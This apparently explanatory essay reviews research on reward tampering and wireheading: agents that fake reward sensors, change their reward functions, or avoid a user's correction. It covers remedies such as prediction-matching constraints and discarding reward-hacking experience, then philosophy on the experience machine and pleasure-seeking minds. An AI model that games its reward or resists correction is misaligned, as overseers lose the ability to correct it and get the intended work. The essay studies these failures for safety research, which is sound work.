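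| Hypothesis | Probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1, the reward it sees fits only the second hypothesis. It concludes that losing is good and that it has achieved a utility of 1, which it prefers to the 0 of the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always behaves like an ordinary reward-seeker, because after any reward r it keeps only the hypotheses under which its present state is worth r.

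They fix this with a constraint. For each action, the agent predicts its reward in two ways: from its knowledge of the world, which includes its sensors, and from its hypotheses about what the designers value. It may take the action only if the two predictions match. If it loses and fixes the sensor at 1, it is certain to see a reward of 1, but its hypotheses give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the action. If it loses with a working sensor, the predictions match, but the expected utility is

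2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

The agent therefore prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether you have any, but deciding to look should not. Taping a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks this rule, because you know in advance what you will see.

One advantage is that the designer does not need to list forbidden acts. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-seeker always chose to fake the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose only from permitted actions, and under most settings none of these distorted its reward.

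The constraint removes the gain from faking but does not detect every fake. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass in the neutral position, where both hypotheses predict 0. More importantly, the proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the two kinds of prediction to agree whenever the sensors work properly. In the simulation, Everitt and Hutter achieved this using two states in which they knew the reward was genuine, but leave open how to do it in general.

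### Tracing the routes to reward

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to work out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. In the diagram for a standard agent, the path the designer intended follows arrows from the agent's action to the next state of the world, and then to the next reward. A second path runs from the action to the next step's reward function, and then to the same reward.

An agent can have a motive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward the agent is trying to maximise. The future reward function lies on such a path, so a standard agent may want to change it, but the path alone does not prove that the agent wants to.

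One remedy is to have the agent score all future states by its present reward function, which its actions can no longer affect. The agent then has no direct reason to influence its future reward functions. It still has an indirect reason if it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in their grid of rocks and diamonds. This time the designer wants diamonds but has mistakenly set the initial weights to reward rocks. A user on the grid corrects the weights if the agent passes by.

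| How the agent scores the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function applies at the time | Sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, foreseeing how a new one would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present function, ignoring that effect | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| By the intended function, using the user's corrections as evidence | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
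| By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user resists correction because it is a realistic agent, meaning that it takes the effects of self-modification into account. Ignoring those effects left the Mars rover open to accidents, but in this case an agent that ignores them lets the user correct it.

The two designs that learn what the user wants can plan for corrections, but they may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. They also have a motive to learn more about the user's wishes, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might interrogate the user by force.

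All these results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

A second kind of tampering corrupts the reward function's input rather than the function itself. For example, a robot might tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues favour Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs, but the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that a parcel is in the right bin as (0.9, 0.1), while an updated model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If nobody updated the reward function too, it would begin to reward the opposite behaviour.

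### Judging each lesson before learning it

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a practical training method. When the agent gets an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behaviour using the agent's present estimate of value. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

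In one test, the agent's task is to push a box upwards, but one tile gives 5 spurious points, and the quickest way to keep collecting them pushes the box down. An ordinary learner collects the points. An agent using the new method predicts that learning from them would lead it to neglect the box, so it doesn't learn from them.

Across four small grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the method did about as well as agents trained on the true objective, while ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards. The agents kept improving at the intended task, so the method did not simply freeze their behavior.

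The agent needs some experience free of exploits before it can tell progress from cheating. To provide this for the grid tasks, the researchers built versions without the exploit, which is possible only if someone already knows what it is. For the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggered the exploits. The checks also take extra computation.

The task most like a delusion box has a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered. In that task, Opryshko and colleagues gave the agent a model of the world unaffected by the bucket for scoring the two copies. The result therefore does not show that an agent could work out for itself that its observations were false.

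### Seeking knowledge

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau suggests that knowledge may be the only worthwhile goal an agent cannot fake. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible.

The first version valued observations it had considered improbable. This works if nothing in the world happens by chance, because every surprise then rules out some theory about how the world works. It fails when there is random noise, which is surprising without being informative. Orseau says his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and accepts that one could call this self-delusion.

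Suppose an agent can either watch a screen that turns black or white at random, or pull a lever that reveals which of two equally likely theories is true. An observation with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so an outcome with probability one half carries 1 bit.

| Action | Surprise, in bits | Change in beliefs, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the screen for the first time | 1 | 0 |
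| Watching the screen for the hundredth time | 1 | 0 |
| Pulling the lever for the first time | 1 | 1 |
| Pulling the lever again | 0 | 0 |

An agent that values surprise will pull the reward lever at most once, but it can watch a screen of random noise indefinitely. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes this entropy-seeking agent from an information-seeking agent, which values only changes in its beliefs. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) developed the information-seeking agent and showed that it does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

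The repaired agent would gain nothing by connecting a random number generator to its own eyes. But the claim that knowledge cannot be faked assumes the agent remembers what it knows. An agent that could erase its memory might make the same discovery repeatedly, if it valued each discovery by what it knew at the time.

The blogger also objects that these agents are not fully self-modifying, because their desire for knowledge stays fixed. The blogger expects that agents able to change this desire would eventually become reward-seekers. But a realistic knowledge-seeker would judge that change by how much it would learn afterwards, so it would have good reason to refuse.

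The blogger also suggests that knowledge-seekers would build reward-seeking agents to gather more data for them. This is more plausible, since a knowledge-seeker might find it useful to send out a thousand robots that got rewards for exploring. It would then face the same design problem people do. A robot that only rewarded itself would send back very little new information, so the knowledge-seeker would want its robots to have to earn their rewards.

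The blogger also objects that a knowledge-seeker could never evolve. Orseau's agents are immortal, but an animal that kept seeking out situations it didn't understand would soon come to harm. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a similar result for agents that explore enough to behave optimally in the long run in any of a wide range of worlds. Under mild assumptions, such an agent eventually either causes any conceivable event or loses the ability to cause it, so it ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

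That theorem is about agents that explore in order to get reward, so it supports the blogger only by analogy. The repaired agent avoids traps it can foresee, but it may have to learn about others by falling into them. In any case, an artificial agent does not have to evolve, and its designers could repair it or keep copies.

For most purposes, a bigger problem is that a knowledge-seeking agent does only what teaches it something. If it were given parcels to sort, it would stop once it had nothing left to learn from them. Hibbard makes the more general point that knowledge-seeking requires a very specialised utility function, while designers want agents that can do many kinds of work.

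### Keeping a self-graded model from settling on one answer

A language model that trains on its own grades may not want anything, so it needs a different kind of remedy. If the model is rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer, one option is to add a bonus for rare answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how strong the bonus must be. They use "exploration" to mean any pressure that keeps a model's answers varied.

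They find three regimes, which are easiest to see with a simpler form of exploration that pulls the model towards giving every answer the same probability. Let c be the strength of the pull. For a problem with ten possible answers and a reward for agreement, they prove the following:

| Strength of the pull | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | The model almost always commits to whichever answer it preferred at the start |
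| Between 0.1 and about 0.28 | The outcome depends on how strongly it preferred that answer |
| Above about 0.28 | It ends up giving all ten answers equal probability |

In the middle regime, a weaker pull is enough to prevent the model from committing if it is applied early. If one answer starts with probability M and the other nine share the rest equally, the pull prevents commitment when c is greater than (10/9)M(1 − M), as long as M is below one half. This threshold is about 0.18 when M is 20% and 0.23 when M is 30%. Once M reaches one half, only a pull from the top regime prevents commitment, and a pull that strong leaves the model with no preference at all.

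A bonus for rare answers can keep answers varied without making them all equally likely, but its effect depends on where in the calculation it is added. GRPO is a common method of training language models on groups of answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

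Take a group of eight in which seven answers agree and one differs. Each of the seven gets a reward of 1, and the odd one gets 0. The bonus for an answer that appears N times is c × log(8/N), using natural logarithms, so the odd answer's bonus is larger by

c × (log 8 − log(8/7)) = c × log 7 ≈ 1.95c

If the program adds the bonus before dividing, the odd answer scores higher when 1.95c is greater than 1, so c must be above 0.51. The division then scales the whole difference, so it can't change which answer scores higher.

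If the program adds the bonus after dividing the agreement rewards by their standard deviation (√7/8, or about 0.33), the division widens the gap of 1 to about 3.02 but doesn't change the bonus. The odd answer then gets the higher reward only if c is above 1.55. For a model whose answers are still varied, a bonus of about 1.38 is enough. A late bonus can therefore work, but it has to be two to three times as strong as one added before the division.

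Hwang and Hwang tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed once at least 95% of the model's responses gave the same answer, and excluded problems on which nearly all its responses agreed from the start. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed, depending on the run. With c at 0.6, at most 2% collapsed when the bonus came before the division, compared with 62% to 77% when it came after.

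The model with the early bonus gave more varied answers, but this variety made its single attempts less accurate. It found a correct answer at least once in 32 attempts on 71% of problems, compared with 56% for the model without the bonus. Its single attempts were right 37% of the time, compared with 48%.

Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of a single problem, that exploration cannot correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike, because it never changes which answers are more probable than others. It can only keep the right answer available for a better judge to find. When a separate model picked the best of 32 attempts, it chose a correct answer on 57% of problems if the attempts came from a model trained with the bonus, and on 53% if they came from one trained without it. The figure was 60% for attempts from the original model, which had not been trained on agreement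 among its own answers.

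## Would pleasure without achievement be a loss?

Designers want to prevent hedonic recursion because they want the work done. When the parcel robot starts blinking, its owner's parcels go unsorted. The robot itself probably loses nothing if it feels nothing. Whether a being that can feel pleasure would lose anything depends on what makes a life good for the one living it.

According to hedonism about well-being, only pleasure and pain matter in themselves to how well a person's life goes. Knowledge, friendship and success are good for a person only so far as they bring pleasure or prevent pain. On this view, someone who could give themselves lasting pleasure would have no reason to regret the achievements they gave up.

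For a hedonist, people who have pleasure without achievement might lack only security. Ten units of pleasure a day add up to 300 if the person starves after 30 days, while six units a day for a year add up to 2,190. A hedonist can therefore criticise someone who starves while pressing a pleasure button without criticising the pleasure itself. This defence covers only real pleasure, so it doesn't apply to an electrode that makes people want the current without liking it.

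### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which you must decide whether to plug in for the rest of your life. You would forget that you had plugged in, and you could program some uncertainty into your experiences. Trustworthy aliens run the machines and let anyone use them, so you need not stay outside to help others.

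Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality when given the 1974 version. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers would not enter the machine and 13% would. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* quotes Nozick's complaint that a person inside has "no actual contact with any deeper reality".

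The usual argument is that people refuse because contact with reality is good for its own sake. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it weakens if something else explains the refusals equally well. One candidate is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. In a version where life outside would be worse, only 3 of 24 people chose reality. If people consistently put reality above pleasure, most should have chosen it.

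De Brigard's sample was tiny, and he didn't give Nozick's original story to a comparison group. Weijers ran larger tests using stories about a stranger called Boris. In one experiment, 60% of students thought Boris should connect to the machine if he had already spent half his life in one, compared with 48% for a similar story that didn't balance his past this way. For a later version of the balanced story, 55% thought he should connect.

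These results suggest that the status quo explains only part of the refusals. Balancing Boris's past changed the answers by about 12 percentage points, but 55% chose the machine for him and only 16% chose it for themselves, a gap of 39 points. Some of the remaining difference may come from people ignoring the rules of the story. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story excludes, such as a fear that the machine would break down. People may also care more about whether their own life is real than whether a stranger's is.

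*Experience machine experiments* describes a rival explanation from Basil Smith, who thinks people want to keep the relationships they already have. That preference need not be a bias. If people would give up pleasure to keep their relationships, that counts against hedonism. But it doesn't show that they value reality, because someone who stays in the machine is keeping simulated friends. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends the bias explanation and adds that people may dislike risk.

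Nozick's machine also differs from hedonic recursion because it provides at least the experience of achievement. Other researchers have tested offers that are closer to hedonic recursion.

| Offer | What the person keeps | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Simulated achievements | 16% |
| A short version of Nozick's story | Simulated achievements | 29% |
| A pill that transforms how life feels | Real life, with feelings that may not fit it | 53% |
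| A machine that gives everyone a constant high | Pleasure alone | 5% |

The two middle figures both come from a study by Hindriks and Douven, and they suggest that many people object more to losing the real world than to unearned pleasure. Only the last offer, from a study by Inglis, removes everything except pleasure. It got very little support, but Inglis asked whether it would be a good future if every sentient being used the machine. People may have answered on moral grounds, or imagined that constant pleasure would be boring. Even a hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure might stay outside for a while, since persuading two other people to plug in would produce more pleasure than plugging in alone.

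Some philosophers avoid the status quo problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one simulated. Most people prefer the real one. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, choosing it doesn't require giving up any pleasure. Even someone who was 95% sure of hedonism should pick the real life, in case hedonism is wrong. The preference therefore doesn't show that anyone would give up pleasure for reality, which a person who controls their own reward would have to do.

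Weijers concludes that his most carefully balanced story gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. That seems right. The surveys have weakened a popular argument against hedonism, but they offer little support for hedonism itself.

### Butler's objection

Nozick asked whether pleasure is enough. In 1729, the English clergyman Joseph Butler had raised the question of how a person who wanted only pleasure would get any. He thought happiness arises when "an appetite or affection enjoys its object". A parent enjoys a child's success because they already want the child to do well. Without any such desires, a person who wished to be happy would have nothing to pursue except the avoidance of pain.

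Kusser and Spohn (1992) restate this as a problem for the standard theory of rational choice in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*. According to that theory, people start with what they want for its own sake and use it to work out the value of each option. They multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. This method fails if the probability of a result depends on how much the person already wants the option.

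Pleasure often depends on what a person already wants. Kusser and Spohn imagine two men watching the same touchdown on television. One is delighted and the other gets nervous, because they support different teams. Similarly, someone choosing a profession can't decide how much to want it just by predicting how satisfying it would be, because the satisfaction depends partly on how much they want it.

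Suppose a woman is considering becoming a violinist, and satisfaction in the job would be worth 10 to her. If she cares about nothing else, her desire for the job should equal the pleasure she expects from it:

desire = 10 × (chance of satisfaction, given that desire)

| Strength of her desire | Chance of satisfaction | Expected pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 8 |

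A desire of 4 is too strong for the pleasure it would bring, but 0 and 8 both fit. If she is indifferent to the violin, she has no reason to want to play it, and if she longs to play, she has good reason to keep longing. Kusser and Spohn consider the rule that she should adopt the strongest desire that fits, which here is 8, but they doubt that people could follow it. Few of us know how satisfying it would be to climb cliffs if we didn't really want to, let alone if we did. We also can't acquire a desire by deciding to have it.

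An agent with full access to itself could start out wanting only pleasure and then give itself a passion for the violin, because the passion would make playing more enjoyable. Butler's objection therefore doesn't rule out the pleasures that depend on such a passion, but the agent would have to stop being a pure pleasure-seeker to get them. Once it loved the violin for its own sake, it might practise even when practising was unpleasant.

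An agent that could give itself a pleasure of 10 directly would have little reason to go to this trouble. Kusser and Spohn allow for cases where desire doesn't affect enjoyment, such as trying an exotic dish and finding out whether you like it. Direct stimulation could work the same way, because the pleasure need not depend on a prior desire. Butler's difficulty largely disappears for an agent with that kind of control.

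Some pleasures would still be hard to reproduce without self-deception. Joy at a child's recovery normally includes the belief that the child has recovered. The agent could give itself only the warm feeling, or it could add the false belief, creating a private experience machine. A hedonist would say that neither version lacks anything if it feels as good, while a critic would say both lack the recovery. Butler's point about where pleasure comes from cannot settle that disagreement.

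Pleasure also helps people correct their desires. Kusser and Spohn describe people who get what they wanted and find it unsatisfying, as when the thrill of rock 'n' roll fades. These people can look for something else to want or learn to enjoy what they have, which Kusser and Spohn don't consider irrational. An agent that felt equally satisfied whatever happened would have no such sign that it had made a mistake.

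### Does an active mind have to suffer?

Pleasure can guide an agent only if some situations feel worse than others. A commenter on the post *A Possible Solution to Hedonic Recursion in Self-Modifying Agents* objected to building such agents, arguing that evolution has already made life on Earth suffer involuntarily and that it would be "really evil" to do this to someone else deliberately.

The blogger replied that the aim was to increase happiness without destroying the self that feels it. The blogger could see only two options: either a mind stays exposed to some suffering, which makes it protect itself, or its happiness stops depending on what happens in the world and it eventually destroys itself, which ends the happiness too. The blogger wanted to find another way but did not think it obvious that one exists.

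One option is to keep pleasure high but let it vary. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to replace suffering with gradients of well-being, so that people would feel better or worse without ever feeling bad. If someone's feelings now range from −5 for a burnt hand to 5 for dinner with friends, they could range from 5 to 15 instead. The differences would be the same, so the person would have just as much reason to avoid burning their hand.

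This answers the reader in principle but doesn't show that a human brain could work this way. A small drop in bliss might not make someone pull their hand off a stove as fast as pain does, and the brain may be unable to make good feelings much stronger without shrinking the differences between them.

Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, offers a more detailed design that distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, from stimulants or anticipation; slow, from opioids or a hug; and spiritual, from a changed view of the big picture. At present, too much of a pleasure weakens its effect and brings on the opposite feeling. He would rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily reduces the response to itself and makes another kind easier to enjoy. He imagines two people who work with great zest in the morning, become wildly creative in the afternoon and relax completely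 at night.

The rotation would stop them from getting stuck in one state, but it would not by itself keep them engaged with the world. If their pleasures changed only with the time of day, they could go through the whole cycle without getting out of bed. To guide them, the pleasures must also depend on what happens. Gómez-Emilsson partly recognises this, since he wants his wireheads to have an accurate picture of their surroundings and to produce information that other people find useful.

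He also admits that the methods don't exist yet. Nobody can reliably control the brain's countermeasures against drugs, and he calls the production of spiritual bliss more of an art than a science. His plan assumes that people will pay enough for discoveries about new states of mind to support those who make them. He hopes they will but doesn't demonstrate it.

### Degradation or faster development?

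Argonov (2008), in *Artificial Programming of Human Needs*, considers what would happen if people could attach pleasure to any activity, or to none. He expects this to speed up human development. His argument is that a rational person cares about both how good life feels and how long it lasts:

utility = average comfort × remaining years

Argonov uses "comfort" to mean how pleasant a state is overall. Someone with a comfort of 10, the most that technology allows, and 40 years to live has a utility of 400. They can raise it only by living longer, and each extra year is worth 10 to them, compared with 2 to someone whose average comfort is 2. He therefore expects very happy people to work on medicine, safety and defeating ageing, and eventually on surviving the death of the Sun.

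Not every kind of stimulation would have this effect. A person who could not work while enjoying it would live like a drug addict, repeatedly returning to a duller state to eat and stay safe. Argonov thinks people would prefer stimulation that stays on while they do other things. But every situation would then feel equally good, so people could recognize danger only by reasoning, a drawback he compares to losing a sense organ. He concludes that the best arrangement would make activities that help people survive feel better than other activities, which is another version of high but varying pleasure.

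People with constant pleasure might not work at all. In 2008, Argonov expected them to do useful jobs without laziness, but Argonov (2014), in *The Pleasure Principle as a Tool for Scientific Forecasting of Human Self-Evolution*, writes that people who use permanent stimulation "will have no motivations for any activity". This may be because, as Argonov supposes in the later paper, expecting something good or bad changes how an animal feels now. For example, a dog that sees a man with a rod beside its food feels afraid and runs away. If a person's comfort never changed, the thought of dying could not frighten them. They would need a motive for staying alive that worked through reasoning alone, as it does for the parcel robot that calculates the value of staying switched on.

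Argonov presents these ideas as hypotheses to test, and notes that nobody has yet found the physical quantity in the brain that corresponds to pleasure. He thinks that if pleasure grows with the total amount of some substance, people might enlarge their brains and fight over resources. If it depends on the substance's concentration, pleasure would reach a limit, and people would peacefully pursue longer lives.

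Even the development Argonov hopes for would be narrow. He expects the entertainment industry to disappear and purely aesthetic art to lose its audience, because the rustle of leaves could give as much pleasure as a masterpiece. Whether that is degradation depends on whether art has value apart from the pleasure it gives, so we can't answer Nozick's question from the forecast. Argonov also warns that rulers could program people to enjoy obedience, and that the same technology might make unlimited suffering possible. He considers this danger serious enough to question whether developing the technology is ethical at all.

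### Would such minds survive competition?

Minds that live for pleasure may also have to compete with minds that don't. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a future in which people can copy their minds onto computers and multiply quickly. Those who spend time on love, games or art might lose out to others who work without rest for tiny economic gains. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to minds that only reward themselves, because they would produce nothing.

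Suppose 99% of a population devotes itself to pleasure and stays the same size, while the other 1% works and doubles every ten years. After a century, the workers make up 91% of the population. The pleasure-seekers are as numerous as before, but they have a small share of the world and may struggle to defend it. Gómez-Emilsson likewise expects people who pursue a single kind of euphoria to disappear unless it also gives them marketable skills.

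If those who enjoy their lives lost this competition to relentless workers, that would not show that their lives were worse. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, its success would not make the result good. He also does not think the outcome is inevitable, since a world authority with no rivals could tax the relentless workers and subsidise those who enjoy their lives. If hedonism is true and self-given pleasure lacks only security, this protection might provide it.

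The 2013 blogger speculates that we see no aliens because they all become wireheads. *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox* makes a similar suggestion about virtual worlds, but concedes that the simplest explanation is that we are the first technological species.

The speculation works only if it holds for every civilisation. If each of 1,000 civilisations independently had a 99% chance of withdrawing into self-reward, we would expect about ten to carry on, and the chance that all of them withdrew would be roughly 1 in 23,000. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a small group within one civilisation could be the exception, if it kept expanding and nobody stopped it. A civilisation of wireheads would also have a strong reason to leave home before its sun died, if Argonov is right that happy people would want above all to go on living.
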